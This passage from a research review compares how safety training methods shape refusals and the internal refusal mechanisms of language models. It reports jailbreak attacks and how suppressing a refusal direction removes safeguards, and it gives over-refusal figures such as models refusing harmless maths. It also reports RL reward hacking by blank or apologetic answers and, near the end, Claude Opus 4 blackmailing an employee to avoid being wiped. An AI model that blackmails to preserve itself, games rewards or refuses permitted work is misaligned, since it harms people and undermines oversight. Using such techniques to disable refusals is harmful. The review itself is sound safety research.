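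- SFT with written reasoning, where the safety examples include an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful before the decision. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

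As in direct preference optimisation (DPO), $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. The first term is the SFT loss per token, and the second shrinks as the preferred answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a frozen reference model.

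If both answers start with $P_\theta = 0.5$, their odds are both 1, and the first term and the unweighted second term are both 0.69. If training then moves the preferred answer to 0.8 and the rejected one to 0.2, the odds become 4 and 0.25, and the terms fall to 0.22 and 0.06. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so their loss was mainly an imitation loss with a small penalty added.

They tested the models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which present harmful requests directly and in six disguises, such as role play or simple ciphers. They measured over-refusal on the safe prompts in XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

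| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Before training | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
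| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, although its lead over SFT with reasoning is within the margin of error for Qwen on StrongREJECT. Plain SFT had the highest over-refusal rate in all three models. Gemma trained with reasoning gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts, even though its results on StrongREJECT and XSTest look nearly ideal.

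The over-refusal figures come from a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they undercount refusals by a model that declines in other words. Qwen is also a weaker test than the other two models, because Nguyen and colleagues turned on its built-in thinking mode only for the version trained with reasoning.

#### Inside the three models

For each version, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. They did this by subtracting the average activations on 256 harmless prompts from the average on 256 harmful ones. In all three models, the directions for SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction for SFT with reasoning. In Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers under SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through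 the network under SFT with reasoning.

They also tested which parts of each model affected refusal by replacing each part's activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one. In Llama trained by SFT, the largest effect came from one attention head (a part that moves information between tokens), which worked against refusal. With written reasoning, the largest effect came from a block that processes each token separately, and this block supported refusal. Under ORPO, the effect was spread over several such blocks. Qwen relied mainly on these blocks under all three methods, so the structure also depends on the starting model.

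Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, "not just data", reshapes how a model computes refusals. Their controls only partly support this. SFT with reasoning uses the same loss as SFT but different example text, so comparing the two shows the effect of changing the data. ORPO uses a different loss, yet it produced refusal directions closer to those of SFT. The clearest internal difference in the study therefore corresponds to a change in data, while changing the loss had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

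The behavioural results are better evidence for the method, because ORPO reduced attack success far more than SFT did. But the data differed too. ORPO trained on rejected answers as well as preferred ones, and it used 11,179 prompts instead of SFT's 20,000. Those prompts appear to come entirely from BeaverTails, in which case every ORPO example concerned safety, compared with one in five for SFT. More training does not explain ORPO's advantage, since at the same batch size and number of passes it made about 260 updates to SFT's 470. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the data would require running SFT on the preferred answers from the same 11,179 prompts, which Nguyen and colleagues did not do.

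*Objective Matters* (2026) makes it harder to credit preference pairs in general. Researchers used several methods to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on grade-school maths. With little data, the model was about equally vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak under each method. With more data, attack success rose fastest under SFT and DPO and slowest under ORPO. DPO and ORPO both learn from pairs, so pairs alone can't explain ORPO's result. ORPO was also not the best method for every dataset.

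#### A proposed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues also propose three properties that good safety training should have. Refusal should not depend on only a few parts of the network, pushing a model towards safety should not damage its general abilities, and developers should be able to correct refusals with small, local changes. None of their methods achieved all three.

They tested the last two properties with steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to a model's activations as it runs. In Gemma, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut attack success by 18.8 percentage points in the version trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the SFT version. General knowledge held steady in Gemma, but in Llama's SFT version, strong steering reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5% to zero. Steering Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal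 lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%. Changing one attention head at a time did not give useful control over any version.

The trade-off appears across these nine trained models, but that doesn't show that the three properties conflict. Part of the case against SFT with reasoning is that its longer answers take more compute to produce, which is not one of the three properties. Nguyen and colleagues count ORPO's over-refusal as a failure to separate safety from ability, even though steering left Gemma's knowledge score intact. A different method, or the same method with better harmless data, might achieve all three properties.

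### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Nguyen and colleagues left out RL because it generates new data during training, which would have disrupted their matched comparison. But those new answers are the main thing RL is supposed to add, so the case that the method matters has to rest on studies that include RL.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, lightly trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in writing, then continued training it with SFT, DPO or RL. They used the same prompts and about the same amount of computation for each method, and trained with each on five mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the prompts were harmful. RL with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting four kinds of attack and answering harmless XSTest prompts. Even RL without reasoning did better overall than SFT with reasoning.

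The size of the gap depended on the attack. One attack, PAIR, uses another model to rewrite a harmful request until it works. Among answers in which the model's reasoning ended properly, PAIR succeeded about 6% of the time against RL with reasoning and 27% against SFT with reasoning. GCG, which uses the model's weights to find a disruptive string of characters, succeeded about 7% and 17% of the time, respectively. SFT with reasoning resisted GCG better than RL without reasoning did, the reverse of their overall order.

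More harmful prompts made the RL models safer but also made them refuse more, while having little effect on the SFT and DPO models. This counts against the view that only the examples matter, since the same change in prompts had different effects under different methods. However, the answers also differed. The SFT model learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's answers, while a moderation service scored the RL model's own answers for harm. RL may have done better partly because the scorer set a stricter standard than DeepSeek-R1's answers did.

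RL also failed badly when the prompts were poorly chosen. In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone and rewarded any harmless answer. A model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could earn full marks by apologising, leaving the answer blank or remarking that cocktails are sweet. The score soon stopped rising, and the model gave shorter answers and began to refuse harmless requests. Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding harmless prompts with a separate score for helpfulness.

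*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found a smaller advantage for RL. It used the prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset with written reasoning, to train two reasoning models by SFT and by RL. On AttaQ, a test of harmful questions scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, the DeepSeek model scored 0.78 with RL and 0.76 with SFT, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81 and 0.78. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, the DeepSeek model scored 0.66 with RL and 0.59 with SFT, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.58 and 0.51.

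The choice of SFT dataset had a much larger effect than switching from SFT on STAR-1 to RL. For the DeepSeek model, SFT on another dataset, SafeChain, gave an AttaQ score of 0.37, the same as before training and less than half the score with STAR-1. For Qwen3-8B, SafeChain lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.49. The training method might matter more against targeted jailbreaks, which Jia and colleagues did not test.

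#### Varying the method and the data together

A better experiment varies both the method and the data, so that their effects can be compared. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, come close to this. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that answers most harmful requests, and trained it to refuse by SFT or by RL with a rule-based score. They paired the harmful examples with one of two sets of harmless data, either general Alpaca instructions or the harmful requests rewritten by GPT-4o to remove only the harm. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet, for instance, became a question about how to open one legally. The rewritten set had only 248 examples, while the Alpaca set used for SFT had about 22,000.

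| Training | Harmless data | Maths problems refused | Harmless JailbreakBench requests refused | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 10% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| SFT | Alpaca | 95.8% | 96% | 99.9% | 0% |
| SFT | Matched | 1.0% | 56% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| RL | Alpaca | 0% | 67% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| RL | Matched | 0% | 18% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

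JailbreakBench's harmless requests mirror its harmful ones. The hard OR-Bench requests are harmless, but even strong models tend to refuse them. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful instructions.

With Alpaca data, the SFT model refused nearly every maths problem and the RL model refused none. This effect of method is large but varies between models. A Qwen model trained by SFT in the same way refused only 30.4% of the problems. On the JailbreakBench requests, changing either the method or the data helped, and changing both helped most. On the hard OR-Bench requests, RL made almost no difference, while the matched data cut refusals by about 40 percentage points under either method. So RL could stop refusals from spreading to unrelated tasks, but the model needed the matched data to learn to tell similar requests apart.

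The matched data reduced safety, and did so more under RL, where the attack success rate reached 9.7%. Xue and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase, so some of the answers they counted may have been harmless.

#### Answers from the current model

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the benefit of training a model on answers it generates during training. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. In their method, OPSA, the model answers a prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model reads that answer with an extra instruction to be safe. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the frozen copy's at every token. The model being trained never sees the extra instruction, so training has to build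 the safer behaviour into its weights.

In a comparison on prompts from SafeChain, OPSA scored higher on average than two forms of SFT. One form used answers from a larger outside model. The other used answers the model itself had written before training, when instructed to refuse harmful requests, with unsafe answers filtered out. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, average scores on a 100-point safety scale, which counts both harmful answers and over-refusals, were 74.5 for outside answers, 85.7 for the model's own fixed answers and 89.7 for OPSA.

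Switching from outside answers to the model's own fixed answers, with the loss unchanged, improved safety by about 11 points, and OPSA added another 4. For reasoning, the switch gained about 1 point and OPSA about 3. Fresh answers may therefore do more to protect a model's other abilities than to make it safer.

Even the 4 points do not measure the effect of fresh answers alone. OPSA also uses a different loss, and Fu and colleagues tested 30 candidates to choose its safety instruction, which strongly affected how safe the trained model became. The results on jailbreaks were mixed. OPSA always did better than SFT when an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer. On one 1.5-billion-weight model, such attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time after OPSA and 14.3% after SFT on fixed answers. Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than SFT on three of the five models.

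### Methods that also train everything else

Lambert describes modern post-training as usually combining SFT, preference training and RL. ChatGPT's early training was widely understood to use a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt and is especially popular for reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches models to reason from written safety rules, also uses RL. Kim and colleagues noted in 2025, however, that the details of such proprietary training remained undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a commercial model's behaviour how much any one method contributes to its refusals.

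Supporters of the data view can fairly reply that none of these algorithms is specific to safety. Kim and colleagues used GRPO for both harmful and harmless prompts and changed only the score. Fu and colleagues adapted OPSA from a method for teaching reasoning. RL also had a large advantage over SFT in the navigation experiment, which had nothing to do with safety. This suggests that the benefit comes from how RL learns in general. Lambert also considers the data the biggest factor in whether RL succeeds.

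The reply refutes the claim that safety training has its own algorithm, but not the claim that the method matters. A developer who switched from RL to SFT with the same prompts could still end up with a model that refuses maths problems. To show that refusals depend on RL more than other habits do, researchers would have to train both refusals and an unrelated habit by each method. None of these comparisons included that test.

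## Whether safety training builds a separate mechanism inside the network

The training method can change how often a model refuses, but researchers can't tell from behaviour alone what has changed inside the network. To show that safety training builds a separate mechanism, they would have to find something that refusals depend on, that serves no other purpose, and that did not exist before safety training. Most experiments test only one of these properties, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

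### The refusal direction

We can picture a token's activations at one layer, up to several thousand numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The refusal direction, which Nguyen and colleagues compared across training methods, is the arrow in that space from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} a(x)$$

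Here $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $S$ is a set of harmless ones, and $a(x)$ is the model's activations at one layer, on one of the last tokens before its answer to request $x$. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, (1, 4). To measure how strongly a new request's activations point in this direction, we multiply them by these two numbers and add the results. Activations of (3, 4) score 3 + 16 = 19, while (2, 2) scores 2 + 8 = 10.

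Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such directions for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. A direction can separate two groups of requests without affecting what the model does, so they also tested whether changing it changed the models' behavior. Suppressing the direction while the models ran largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

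Suppressing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Scores on standard tests fell by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, which asks about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse.

This is strong evidence that refusals depend on something narrow, but weaker evidence about what that something represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and accept that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The intervention was also less effective on one family of models. With the direction disabled, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

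### Several directions with one effect

Arditi and colleagues kept only the most effective direction for each model, so their method could not show whether others would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more by starting from random directions, rather than averaging activations. They adjusted these by gradient descent until the directions controlled refusals with little effect on ordinary answers. They found cones of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive proportions, and every mixture in these cones controlled refusals. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions.

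Directions at right angles can still interact, because suppressing one in an early layer may change another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where intervening on one leaves the others unchanged, and again found several. Their search shows that many directions can control refusals, but a model may not use all of them when it refuses without intervention.

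Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds involved crime or hate speech, and others involved questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. The researchers compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. The true differences may be larger, because the researchers computed ten of the directions with the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes those directions look more alike.

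Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. The directions were more clearly separate when Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction. Safety refusals collapsed, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for a refusal on other grounds.

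To see what the directions have in common, they used sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Many features were active in several kinds of refusal, and others in only one or a few. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly divides each refusal direction into a common part and a part specific to the type of refusal. In a control test, random directions did not raise refusals in the same way, so the increase doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

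A model therefore seems to have a mechanism for declining requests that is partly separate from its other abilities. But the model also uses much of that mechanism to give answers such as "you haven't attached the file", so it is not exclusive to safety.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether recognition and refusal are separate, and found a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. They also found that a model may internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it, which is one way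 over-refusal can arise.

Detecting harm and refusing can also take place in different layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model on English and several Indian languages. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, in the middle of the network, where the activations carry little information about the user's language. The change that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines no higher than 0.10. It was concentrated in much later layers, growing in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. A model like this can detect harm in all its languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

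Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked how much of a model's moral knowledge affects its refusals. The main test swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 7B. As the swapped part included more moral information, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusals stopped growing at about the level of a single harm direction. Suppressing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgements almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75.

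Refusals in OLMo-3 depend on a narrow signal of harm and make little use of the model's broader moral knowledge. But a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B found that its refusals did depend on broad moral content.

### A small weight change aimed at unsafe inputs

These experiments used finished models. Jain and colleagues instead tracked a small model during safety training, using an artificial language that gave them complete control over the data.

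Each input in this language combines task tokens, which stand for verbs such as "design", with text tokens, which stand for the things those verbs apply to, such as "bicycle" or "bomb". Each task token names a rule for replacing every symbol in the text with another, and the correct output is the text that results from applying the rules. Jain and colleagues defined safety by the combination of task and text, because "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are both safe.

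They trained the model in three stages:

1. In pretraining, it learned to predict text and outputs in the artificial language.
2. In instruction tuning, it learned to carry out the tasks.
3. In safety training, it learned to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token, which stands for a stock refusal, while still carrying out safe tasks.

For the last stage they compared SFT, DPO and unlearning.

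Under all three methods, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters. After training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the spread in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% for the main direction in the safe cluster. This resembles what Arditi and colleagues found in chat models, although Jain and colleagues measured it differently. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B also showed separate clusters.

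#### What "null space" means

Jain and colleagues then looked for the change in the weights that had produced the clusters. They subtracted a weight matrix before safety training, $W$, from the same matrix afterwards to get $\Delta W$, and found that $\Delta W$ mostly adds output in the null space of the original weights.

The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to illustrate this:

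$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 + x_2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so it lies in the null space of $W$. The second output of $W$ is always zero, so no input can give (0, 1). Such unreachable output directions form the null space of the transposed matrix $W^\top$, which swaps the rows and columns of $W$. The null space of $W^\top$ is the one that matters for the experiment.

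Suppose a safe request has activations (1, 1) and an unsafe one has (2, 0). The original matrix turns both into (2, 0), so later layers can't tell them apart. Now suppose safety training adds this change:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ x_1 - x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the safe request, the change adds (0, 0), so the output stays at (2, 0). For the unsafe request, it adds (0, 2), so the output becomes (2, 2). The output for the unsafe request now has a component that the original matrix could not produce, and later layers can use it to trigger a refusal.

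Real weight matrices have few exact zeros, so Jain and colleagues treated a direction as unreachable if it fell outside the directions that account for 99% of a matrix's strength. Near the end of the network, most of $\Delta W$'s output fell in these unreachable directions. $\Delta W$ also had almost no effect on safe inputs and a much larger effect on unsafe ones.

Applying only part of the weight change $\Delta W$ weakened the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. Applying more than the full amount to the model trained by SFT made it more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs.

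#### The comparison with instruction tuning

As a baseline, Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on ordinary instruction following. The resulting weight change had a much smaller component in the null space. This is the best evidence in this literature that safety training and ordinary fine-tuning change a network differently, even when both use SFT.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so more instruction tuning could mostly refine what it already did, while safety training taught it a new output for inputs it used to answer normally. A fairer control would teach the model to output the null token for some harmless combination of task and text. If the same pattern appeared, it would be a general result of teaching a model to treat some inputs as exceptions. Jain and colleagues do not report such a test.

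### Weight directions that also help with maths

If the weight changes from safety training were specific to safety, developers could protect them while adapting a model to new tasks. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights.

The researchers calculated two weight changes, one between a base model and the developer's aligned version, and the other between the base model and a version they had fine-tuned themselves on safe answers from BeaverTails. For each, they used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in which a matrix had changed by the size of the change. They treated the top-ranked directions as a candidate safety structure.

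They then trained the models further on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along the top directions. For comparison, they kept the part along the same number of random directions. Models learned more maths from the maths problems, and became more harmful after training on the harmful answers, with the top directions than with the random ones.

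Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data raised its maths accuracy from 47% to 60% and its average harm score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. On its own, the part of the weight change along the top half of the directions gave 55% and 1.80, while the part along random directions gave 52% and 1.68. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether the change is useful or harmful.

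The symmetry is weaker in the largest Qwen model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the top half of the directions gave the same maths accuracy as random ones (75%) but a higher harm score (1.60 compared with 1.48). Ponkshe and colleagues still found no way to filter out harm alone. When they removed the top directions from the change produced by the mixed data, maths accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

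Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety structure outside the top directions of those first two changes. If one existed, training that strengthens safety and training that destroys it should both alter that structure, so their weight changes should overlap more with each other than with the change from maths training. Instead, the greatest overlap was between maths training and harmful training for the developers' aligned versions, and between maths training and safety training for the versions the researchers had made safe themselves. They repeated their weight tests on a model made safe with DPO alone and got the same results.

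Activations showed a similar pattern. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the activations from 5,000 harmless maths prompts with those from 5,000 prompts in each of two harmful collections. The activations from the two harmful collections sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from the maths prompts.

### Refusals before safety training

A structure that safety training built should be missing from base models. Arditi and colleagues checked this in four pairs of base and chat models. They took the refusal direction from each chat model and measured how strongly the base model's activations pointed along it. The values were high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the direction already exists after pretraining and that safety training repurposes it.

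Some base models already refuse harmful instructions. In one test, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B received 100 such instructions in a format that labels a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' rate to more than 88%. In the Gemma and Qwen base models, suppressing the direction almost eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models. In these two models, later training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

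LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. Its base version refused about half of the harmful instructions, but its refusals were short and blunt. When steered with its own refusal direction, it often said that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Suppressing the refusal direction stopped refusals in Vicuna but not in the base version. Either later training had changed the mechanism more deeply in this model, or the base model was too weak to give a clear result, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction.

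#### Assistant-written text in pretraining data

The exception led to a dispute about these base models' training data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may contain refusals that ChatGPT wrote. Developers may also have blurred the boundary between pretraining and later training. Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If Qwen 1.5 had similar treatment, neither model is a good example of a network before any safety training.

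But assistant-written text can't be the whole explanation. Meta collected the web text for LLaMA 1 before ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, an open model trained on an older public dataset, also refused 13% of harmful requests. People write "sorry, I can't help with that" online for many ordinary reasons, and a base model continuing the words of an "assistant" may predict that a helpful but law-abiding character would say it. Assistant-written text could still explain why the newer base models' refusals are so similar in style to those of chat models.

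#### Taking directions from base models to chat models

The experiments on base models used refusal directions from chat models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and got very different results. They computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to the chat version, which normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Suppressing the chat model's own direction reduced this to 1%, but suppressing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

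Du and colleagues ran similar tests on a truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones. The base model's direction worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. So later training does not replace every direction, and it changed the refusal direction much more than the truthfulness direction. The change to refusal may be gradual, though. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose only later training was SFT, the base model's refusal direction still made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

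Reblitz-Richardson found a similar contrast in OLMo-3, whose developers have published checkpoints from many stages of training. The directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining. SFT rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they hardly changed afterward. The refusal direction in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the one in the finished model, which is above chance but far from a match. The cosine was no higher at any of 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so the final refusal direction was not forming gradually during pretraining.

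### Reconciling the results

A direction can be present in a base model without being the main difference between harmful and harmless requests there, so the seemingly contradictory findings on base models may be compatible. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (0, 1), and the difference between the two groups' averages in the base model is (6.5, 1). The cosine between them is about 0.15, close to the value in OLMo-3, but harmful requests in the base model still score one unit higher on average along the chat model's direction. If scores along that direction vary little from one request to another, one unit is enough to tell the groups apart.

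In this example, Arditi and colleagues' test would show that the chat model's direction exists in the base model, while Du and colleagues' test would show that the base model's own direction works badly in the chat model. Both results would be correct. Later training may have picked out a weak signal that was already in the base model and built a connection from it to refusals.

Jain and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues also measured different weight changes. In the artificial language, Jain and colleagues measured $\Delta W$ as the difference between a model that already followed instructions and the same model after safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues started from base models, so their weight changes also reflect learning to answer questions at all, which we would expect to help with maths. Jain and colleagues' checks on Llama have the same problem because they compared chat models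 with pretrained ones. Only their experiments in the artificial language cleanly separate safety training from instruction tuning.

The two results could both hold even with the same starting point. Ponkshe and colleagues asked which weight directions are useful for learning, while Jain and colleagues asked which inputs a particular weight change affects. A weight change along a direction that helps with many kinds of learning can still affect almost only unsafe requests.

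The overlap in activations does not rule out a narrow refusal direction either. Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole sets of directions, starting with those along which activations vary most. Their overlap score is an average, so two sets of 100 directions that match on 99 and differ on one would score 0.99. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's refusal direction is among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least. Ponkshe and colleagues also recorded activations at the last token of the model's answer, while Arditi and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson examined tokens just before the answer begins. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against a large region of the network that handles only safety, but weak evidence against a small one.

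There is strong evidence from many models that refusals depend on a narrow structure. The evidence that this structure serves only safety is poor, because much of it also helps the model decline requests for other reasons. In several models, the ability to recognise harm clearly comes from pretraining, while the connection from recognition to refusal seems to form or change a great deal during post-training. Post-training also includes general instruction tuning, so the safety examples may not account for all of that change. To measure their contribution, researchers could train the same base model with and without those examples and compare the refusal directions.

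## The case for teaching reasons and principles, not only refusals

A refusal shows a model what to do with one request, but not why. Some researchers accept that safety training is training on data, but think refusals and careful answers are the wrong data to focus on. They argue that a model can generalise from examples of good behaviour in too many ways, and that text explaining the behaviour reduces the number. They would be wrong if models trained on explanations behaved no better in unfamiliar situations than models trained on the same amount of equally good text without them.

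Much of their evidence concerns agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as email. The tests measure whether an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill, so these results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

### How identical examples can teach different values

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on chats in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The chats fit a general preference for affordable things or for American things, or only a taste in cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this ambiguity to test whether text from earlier training affects what a model learns from fine-tuning.

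They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. For each spec, they produced a varied set of synthetic documents discussing it and trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model on them. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Both models then went through SFT on the same cheese chats.

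The first model's answers then favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less consistently, so both the documents and the chats contributed.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why this happens, although a neural network doesn't literally calculate it:

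$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Here $A$ is the affordability principle, $B$ is the pro-American one, and $D$ is the set of cheese examples. If both principles predict the examples equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, however many examples there are, so fine-tuning doesn't change the odds between the principles. If the documents have already moved those odds from 1 to 20, they stay at 20.

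Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. A refusal to help a burglar pick a lock fits both "don't help people harm others" and "don't discuss locks".

### Correct behaviour with and without stated reasons

Anthropic changed Claude's safety training after its models behaved badly as agents in tests with fictional scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system that handles email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the employee responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time.

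In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame a gap in the training data. Most of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that when the setting was unfamiliar, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining, partly from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

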